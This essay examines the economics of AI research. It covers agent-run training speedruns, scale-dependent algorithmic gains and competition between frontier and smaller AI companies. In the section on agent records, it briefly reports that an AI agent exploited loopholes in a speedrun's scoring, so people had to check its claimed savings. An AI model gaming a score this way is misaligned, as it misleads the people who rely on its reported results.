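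Fable 5 ran on eight H200 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 8.7 days of computing costs about $5,000, not counting the charge for the AI model itself. The cut in steps equals about 19 savings of 1 per cent, at roughly $270 each. That is close to the $200 that METR estimated for the earliest speedrun records, when people were mostly bringing in known techniques. The similarity is plausible because Fable 5 was also exploring what people had already explored, and none of the 18 models produced a fundamentally new method. The comparison is rough, since Fable 5's savings are measured in steps and the speedrun records in seconds.

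Going beyond the human record cost much more. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect ran two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the same version of the contest. They cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 per cent, after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $42,000, although much of it went on catching up with the human record. The agents were good at combining and adjusting methods people had published, but made no progress when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas.

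Other agents have also set records. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that cut the original speedrun from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June, a saving of nearly 3 per cent. In a similar contest for training an image classifier, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable beat the record by 7.6 per cent, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve it. Fable also exploited loopholes in the scoring, so people had to check which of its savings were real.

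### What cheaper research would change

Suppose AI agents reduce the price of a 1 per cent saving from $2,500 to $250. The break-even scale falls to $25,000, and a developer spending $100,000 a year now gains $750 by doing the research alone. The developer spending $1 billion gains only an extra $2,250 from the same improvement. It benefits more if cheap agents let it pursue many improvements that its researchers had no time for, as happened with Meta's backlog of slow programs. Small developers would still do better to share, because a thousand of them paying $250 each for the same discovery would spend $250,000 in total.

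Cheaper AI models alone would not bring the price down that far. If experiments make up 80 per cent of the cost, as they did in many of METR's runs, a free model would cut the total by only a fifth. Better agents could save more by choosing their experiments carefully, as people already do. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

For large models, the cost of the final test matters most. If an idea costs $250 instead of $2,500 but the test still costs $2 million, the break-even scale remains about $200 million a year. Agents could then produce far more ideas than anyone can afford to test, and the developers with the most computing power could test the most. Cheap research would help small developers make better small models, but it would do much less to help them compete with the largest companies.

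## Training algorithms that save more at larger scale

In the speedrun examples, an improvement that saved a small developer 1 per cent also saved a large developer 1 per cent, which was more money because the large developer's bill was bigger. Some of the most important changes in AI training have cut the cost of large training runs by a bigger percentage than the cost of small ones.

Researchers express the size of an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Suppose an old algorithm needs an amount of compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only C/f(C). Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain, and the share of compute saved is

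1 – 1/f(C).

If f(C) is 2 whatever the value of C, every developer saves half. In a scale-dependent improvement, f(C) changes with C. One simple form that rises is

f(C) = (C/C₀)^γ,

where C₀ is the amount of compute at which the two algorithms do equally well, and γ sets how fast the gain grows. In this table γ is 0.1, and the algorithms tie on a training run that costs $1,000.

| Cost with the old algorithm | Compute-equivalent gain | Share saved | Money saved |
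|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.3 | 21% | $2,100 |
| $1 million | 2.0 | 50% | $500,000 |
| $100 million | 3.2 | 68% | $68 million |

The cost gap between old and new training algorithms keeps widening well past the break-even scale, unlike the gap between the three manufacturers. When an old training run is ten times as large, matching it with the new algorithms costs only 7.9 times as much.

These savings depend on the compute used in a single training run. A company that trains a thousand small models can spread its research costs over as much compute as one that trains a single huge model, but it gets only the saving available at small scale. Copying also helps small developers less, because even if everyone can use the new algorithm for free, the developer with the largest training run saves the largest share of its compute.

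### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher replaces one part of a working system with an older version and measures the loss of efficiency. The test system was a small transformer, the design that today's language models use, with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the newer parts improved efficiency only slightly. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each step of processing instead of after it. A better optimizer gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding the position of each word gave 1.44. Changing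 the schedule for slowing down learning made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

The gains also overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

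The transformer itself, introduced in 2017, was a bigger change. It replaced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer can process all the words in a passage at once during training. In small models, switching from an LSTM to a transformer with all the newer parts gave a gain of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and one further design change raised the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times short of 22,000.

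Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. About 1.9 of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. Multiplying compute by ten cut the rest of the loss by about 19 per cent for the transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM.

These rates determine how the gain grows. If the reducible loss falls as C^–α for the old design and C^–β for the new one, then f(C) is proportional to

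C^(1 – α/β).

The measured values were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the exponent is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The four changes made since 2017 barely altered the transformer's rate, so their gain seems to be about the same at every scale. Together, the changes that helped equally at all scales gave a gain of less than tenfold.

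### Dividing compute between the model and its data

The second scale-dependent improvement corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI concluded that, as compute grew, model size should grow much faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at Google DeepMind found that the two should grow together. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion and was trained with the same compute on a quarter as much text.

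Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It gives these values, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

| Compute under the old rule | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOPs | 2.6 |
| 10^19 FLOPs | 1.0 |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 1.2 |
| 10^22 FLOPs | 3.4 |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 7.3 |

As training runs get larger, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule first shrinks, because the two rules converge, and then grows past about 10^19 FLOPs. The Chinchilla paper was public, but a developer training at 10^19 FLOPs had nothing to gain from it, while one training at 10^23 FLOPs could cut its compute by 86 per cent. This assumes that developers had been following the old rule, and it is often unclear whether they had.

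### How far the results stretch

To estimate the effect on real models, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. The combined gain was about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms, and the first two account for 88 per cent of the total.

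At 10^16 FLOPs, by contrast, better algorithms may have brought a total gain of only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would give a 32-fold gain in ten years. A developer training very small models may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the speedrun's. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also warn that researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs at large scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the AI research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho objected that an earlier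 version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

Some independent evidence supports the transformer's growing advantage at intermediate scales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses translation results from the original transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. The growing advantage is therefore much better established than the 3,360-fold total.

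The share due to scale-dependent improvements could be higher than 88 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

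Some techniques favour small developers instead. Forethought describes a study in which filtering out poor training text helped when compute was scarce but did harm when it was plentiful. Sanderson and colleagues combined three common improvements and got a gain of 3.5 in a model with about 50 million parameters, but only 1.8 in one with 110 million. Techniques like these can save a small developer a larger percentage, although a large developer may still save more money.

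### The dispute over the rate of progress

Improvements that depend on scale make it hard to measure how fast algorithms are getting better. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a field that switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Someone using a common method would then measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

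Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2. The comparison with ordinary transformers is more useful for understanding competition today, because nobody has to compete with developers of LSTMs any more. The transformer still favours large developers, because extra compute improves a model more than it did with LSTMs.

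Many published estimates do not address this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, with results ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. They assumed the rate was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test whether it was.

Byrnes also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year in 2025. At that rate, they would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes suspects that the estimate counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity, but connecting newly bought chips lowers that to 40 per cent. If its engineers restore it to 60 per cent, the company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who measures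 compute growth by the number of chips has already counted that capacity.

Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He has never trained a language model, and much of his estimate relies on Gundlach and colleagues' results, so it does little to confirm them. He checked it against nanochat, Karpathy's open project, which matched GPT-2's performance for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. These guesses multiply to 600, but many other combinations would too.

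Better data may matter more than either side's figures for algorithms imply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that improvements in training text since 2019 contributed more than improvements in models, but they called it "naive" to conclude that the work on models had mattered little. Their experiment was small, and small experiments understate model changes that help mainly at large scale.

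### What developers were looking for

Past improvements may have favoured large scale because developers were looking for improvements of that kind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise this possibility in an appendix to their model of AI that speeds up AI research. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the compute used in training. The usual assumption is

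capability = A × T.

An extreme form of scale dependence would be

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100 under either rule. Raising A to 1,000 then lifts capability to 10,000 under the first rule, but leaves it at 100 under the second. The better algorithms are useless until the developer has more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress so far has favoured large scale. But developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well with it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this influence of incentives on the direction of research directed technical change.

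The speedrun gives this reply some support. Its contributors had to work on one small model, and they cut its training time about 31-fold in under two years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold for very small training runs over a whole decade. However, their estimate counts FLOPs, while the speedrun measures time on a fixed set of chips and so includes savings from using the chips more efficiently.

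If Cunningham and colleagues are right, large developers' advantage depends partly on which problems researchers work on. The transformer saves a small developer less than it saves a large one, and the small developer can't change that, but it can work on problems that large developers neglect.

### Recognising an improvement in a small test

A scale-dependent improvement can look worthless in a small experiment. Josephson (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI. A transformer ordinarily keeps several separate records of the words it has already processed, but with multi-query attention it keeps one shared record, which saves memory. When the technique appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and according to Josephson its benefits were not obvious. Developers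 later used it in several much larger models.

Sanderson and colleagues tested how multi-query attention affects training. In their smaller model, its compute-equivalent gain was 0.67, meaning it needed about 50% more compute than ordinary attention. In the larger model, the gain was 0.93. Someone who tested only the smaller model would probably have rejected the technique.

Multi-query attention is a weaker example than it looks, because it did not beat ordinary attention in either test. Its main purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run. The original 2019 paper had already reported that a model using it could generate text about 12 times as fast, so anyone who measured speed could see the benefit. That benefit became more valuable as models grew.

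The Chinchilla rule is a better example. It makes little difference between about 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, so tests in that range would hardly have revealed its value. Byrnes suggests that the error in the old rule wasn't corrected until 2022 partly because it didn't matter much until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive training runs. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive the old rule.

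Small tests can also make a technique look too good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

A developer can reduce both kinds of error by testing an idea at several small sizes and measuring how the gain changes. These tests can be inexpensive. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an old type of Nvidia chip. Even in their smallest comparison, the transformer was far ahead of the LSTM. In response to Josephson's argument, the researcher Tom Davidson has similarly objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments.

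Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers can afford. The company can therefore measure the trend much closer to the scale at which it will use the technique. The old rule for dividing compute, which Kaplan and his colleagues also extrapolated from smaller models, shows the risk of measuring further below that scale.

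Forethought adds that more compute makes it easier to notice improvements that help more at larger scale. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, a good one would have been 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient. Researchers with large computers could have discovered the transformer without much skill or luck.

This gives large developers an advantage in making discoveries as well as using them, much as Meta's huge fleet lets it detect slowdowns that a small fleet would miss. That advantage doesn't necessarily raise their research productivity, because larger experiments cost more. An experiment that costs ten times as much as a small one has to yield ten times the improvement on average to be as productive per dollar.

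## Frontier AI companies and their smaller rivals

Companies with large computing budgets gain more from some techniques and are more likely to discover them. This advantage won't last if smaller rivals can pick up the discoveries cheaply. People often treat two different fixed costs as one. A developer spreads the cost of training a particular model, such as GPT-4, over everyone who uses that model. It spreads the cost of finding a technique that makes models cheaper to train or run over every model that benefits from the technique. A rival can copy a technique without repeating the research, but it must still pay for its own training run.

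Estimates of a model's cost usually cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of those runs with three companies' other spending on computing for research and development. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

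| Company and period | Total research computing | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |

The last column includes experiments, AI-generated training data and models that the companies never released, so it doesn't measure only the search for better techniques. The shares are also rough estimates, because Denain and Wu had to guess how efficiently the two Chinese companies used their chips.

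If a rival had known everything OpenAI learned from its experiments in 2024, it could have skipped the experiments and trained the same final models for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget. A company with a tenth of the compute therefore has a chance of keeping up, but only if research findings spread freely between companies.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra argue that the AI market will become concentrated. They start from the high cost of training a model compared with answering one more question. Spending on compute for the largest training runs had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As training costs rise, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers.

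But the market is growing too. In the simple model of entry described earlier, the number of firms depends on the square root of the ratio of the market's size to the cost of entry. If the cost of entry triples each year while the market doubles, the number of firms falls by about 18 per cent a year. If the market quadruples instead, the number rises by about 15 per cent. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the market or the cost of entry would grow faster.

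They also point to customers' reluctance to switch, the training data that users supply, and the help that a good model gives in building the next one. They fear that AI will develop as online platforms did, where years of fierce competition and heavy losses left only one or a few companies. They saw early signs of this in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Yet a lead can disappear quickly. By their own account, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had surpassed the original version.

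*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, argues that the industry will stay competitive. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. High fixed costs create one only if they are large compared with the market. Goldstein and Salib suggest that training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On those figures, the market is easily large enough to support competitors.

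Those figures leave out most of the research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. This implies that OpenAI spent around $8 billion on research computing in 2025, more than half of its revenue. Goldstein and Salib accept that the leading companies lose money, and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But a company has to keep making that investment to stay at the frontier.

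Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger for companies content to be slightly behind. They cite an estimate that better techniques halve the cost of training a model of given quality every eight months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, and it performed far better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's research. Goldstein and Salib reply that GPT-4's figure also leaves out OpenAI's research, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. This last claim is true of companies that copy DeepSeek, but DeepSeek itself had to pay for the research.

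They also doubt that a large user base gives a company much of a lead. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on records of what users typed. Customers may also like different things about ChatGPT and Claude, and pay for both. These are good reasons to expect more than one company to survive, but they don't lower the cost of reaching the frontier.

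### How far behind should a small company be?

The growth rates in these two papers give a rough estimate of how far a smaller company should trail the leader. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.1-fold a year. Halving the compute needed every eight months is equivalent to a further 2.8-fold a year. Together, these make the leaders' effective compute grow nearly 12-fold a year. At that rate, a company that always had a tenth of the leader's compute, and equally good techniques, should trail by about 11 months.

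DeepSeek did much better than that with R1, a model released in January 2025 that works through a problem in writing before answering. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that R1 was 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score on an index of AI ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, its first model of this kind, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The index may overstate R1's ability, but DeepSeek had probably also found some way to make up for its lack of compute.

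Epoch AI considers three ways a smaller company could close the gap with the leaders: inventing techniques faster than they do, copying their techniques, or training on the outputs of their models. Any of these could improve the small company's models, but the gap closes only if the small company benefits more than the large one. For example, if the large company has ten times as much compute and both become twice as efficient, the large company keeps its tenfold advantage.

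### Inventing faster

Cost spreading puts smaller AI companies at a disadvantage, because the same percentage saving is worth only a tenth as much to a company with a tenth of the computing bill. The smaller company has to look for larger percentage savings or cheaper research.

This may explain why some small companies take more risks. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes them to try unusual ideas that could save a lot of it, while leading companies hesitate to risk a huge training run on an untested method. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

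Leading AI companies can run more experiments than their smaller rivals and try them at larger scales, which matters for techniques whose benefits grow with compute. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most of the biggest advances, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that companies with more compute probably innovate faster.

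A small company that makes a discovery may not keep the benefit to itself for long. DeepSeek, for example, released its models and described its methods, so OpenAI could use them too.

### Copying the leaders

Knowing that something is possible helps a follower a lot, even if it doesn't know exactly how the leader's system works. In 2020, DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but initially gave only a broad description of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, using about half as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1's release.

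Copying can save a smaller company a lot of research, but the leading companies also learn from others. They hire researchers from smaller companies and universities, and can study any model a rival releases. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying favours small companies by much. It still seems likely to favour them somewhat, since OpenAI's $4.5 billion of research computing should have produced more worth copying than MiniMax's $109 million.

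The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai both put more than three-quarters of their research computing into something other than final training runs. If they could copy everything they needed, they would have little reason to experiment and would use most of that computing for final runs, so they clearly still had to do research of their own. MiniMax does spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as copying would predict, but the difference nearly disappears when Denain and Wu leave out the cost of training MiniMax's video models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to measure how much copying helps.

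Copying also takes time. If a company learned a new technique the day a leading model came out, and its own training run took three months, it would already be three months behind when the run finished.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer has a strong model answer a large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. A follower that distills a leader's model benefits from the leader's training run as well as its research, without paying for either. This is the only method that clearly helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from, though leaders do use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

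Training a model on the output of a stronger one can be inexpensive. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from R1 to pass on some of its abilities to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, which Epoch AI estimates could have supplied about 100 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the price that Korinek and Vipra give for an OpenAI model in 2024, that much text would cost about $1 million, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

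The results depend on the size of the model that learns. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. On easier mathematics problems, even the smallest scored 83.9 per cent, compared with R1's 97.3 per cent. A follower can therefore reproduce a particular skill in a small model much more easily than it can everything the larger model does.

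Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for general ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. The evidence for this is limited. One of Epoch AI's better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the reason. Distilled models may also do well on standard tests and badly elsewhere. A company that wants its model to reason well in many settings probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

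It is hard to prove who has distilled from whom. Anthropic also named DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, in its accusation. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

The dispute matters for cost spreading because distillation weakens a company's ability to profit from its own research. A company might spend billions on research and training, expecting to recover the money from its customers, but one of them could use the product to build a competitor. The leader can look for suspicious accounts and block them, or offer its best models only to customers it trusts. Both measures would slow followers, but the second would also reduce the leader's sales.

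### Compute and "secret sauce"

These arguments leave open how much a company's private techniques contribute to its success. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

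ln[y / (1 – y)] = constant + β·log₁₀(c) + period + company + remainder.

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for lucky guesses, and c is the compute used to train it. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the company term captures whether a developer's models do better than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

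The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and the estimate of β is 0.79. If a leader's model scores 80 per cent, a rival with equally good techniques but a tenth of the compute has log-odds lower by 0.79 and scores about 64 per cent. The rival is at a clear disadvantage but can still compete, which helps explain why cheaper models find customers.

Mertens and colleagues then used the equation to explain two changes. One is the improvement in the best model, from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the fall in the compute that major developers needed to score at least 15 per cent. An Nvidia model reached that score with a fiftieth of the compute used by an earlier Google model.

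| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | –1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | –1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than all of the improvement in the best model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Companies' own techniques mattered much more among small models, where they contributed about as much as the progress that everyone shared.

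Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. A company's advantage may come from better data or from using stronger models as teachers, as well as from inventiveness. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. A company with a valuable secret apparently doesn't benefit equally from it in every model.

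The finding about the frontier is less precise than it sounds. It relies on a comparison of two models. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train one of them, GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, though they got a similar pattern when they dropped all such estimates. They also left out reasoning models. When they added ten, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Their equation also assumes that a better technique multiplies the value of compute by the same amount at every scale. If some techniques help large training runs more, the equation may count part of their benefit as an effect of compute.

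If the finding is roughly right, the leaders stay ahead mainly because they can afford larger training runs, and less because they know things that others don't. They still benefit from spreading costs over more users, but mainly the cost of training each model. A $1 billion training run costs $1 per user for a company with a billion users, and $100 per user for one with ten million.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

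Cheaper training lets more companies build a model of a given quality, but it doesn't necessarily help them catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can do more with the money it already spends.

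Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a training run and a smaller company spends $100 million. A model that can do a junior accountant's work costs $1 billion to train, so only the leader has one. Two years later, better chips and techniques have made training ten times cheaper. The smaller company can now build the accounting model, and far more people have access to that ability. But the leader is still as far ahead as before, because its $1 billion now buys a model that would have cost $10 billion two years earlier.

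In practice, the leaders also raise their spending faster than their rivals, which widens the gap. They may keep some of their techniques secret, so that their costs fall faster than their rivals' costs.

Small companies can catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Customers who only need their invoices sorted likewise gain little from a leading company's more capable model. In other work, a slight advantage is worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of share trading and lawsuits, where the aim is to beat an opponent who may be using a rival's model. AI companies serve both kinds of customer, so the industry can be competitive in some markets and concentrated in others.

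### Five companies at the frontier

At the end of 2025, five American and British developers had far more compute than most of their rivals. Epoch AI estimates their capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
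| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. But even the smallest of the five had about a third as much capacity as the largest. Each can afford most of the research the others can, so cost spreading gives the largest only a modest advantage. The gap between these five and a company like MiniMax is much wider. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, more than ten times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spend on research computing in a year.

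The frontier does not seem to be narrowing to a single company. Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four in November 2024, and all four are still among Epoch AI's five, with xAI now called SpaceXAI. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. This pattern fits Sutton's theory of sunk costs, which predicts that a growing market will keep a steady number of leaders, each spending more, though two years is a short time to judge by.

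A new competitor needs a lot of money. Anthropic's share-offering documents show that it had raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A newcomer can rent computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, instead of building data centres, but it still has to persuade investors to pay for it. This was possible quite recently. xAI, founded in 2023, reached the top three within 17 months, though its founder, Elon Musk, had unusually good access to money.

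Chinese developers also face American export controls, which limit the chips they can buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, although smuggling, renting compute abroad and better Chinese chips could change this.

### Competition a few months behind

Most of the pressure on the leaders comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each release, Raschka measured how much earlier a proprietary model had reached the same score.

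| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag shows no clear trend between Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and Ergo, released in December 2026. The leaders' spending grew enormously over this period, but the best open models did not fall further behind. Amazon has the longest lag in the table despite being one of the world's largest cloud-computing companies, so access to money and chips does not guarantee a model close to the frontier.

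The lag also depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity skills than these general scores suggest. All such comparisons use publicly available models, and a leading company may have had a better one for months before releasing it.

Customers pay much less if they accept a model slightly behind the best. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60 per cent as much to use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

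Many customers have already switched to open models, at least for some work. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies, had open weights. OpenRouter's rankings overstate their popularity, since most people who use Claude or ChatGPT go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. A Mozilla survey of software developers also found that open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product. Mozilla attributes this to poor tools for running open models rather than to the models themselves. Setting up and maintaining the servers is another fixed cost for a small business.

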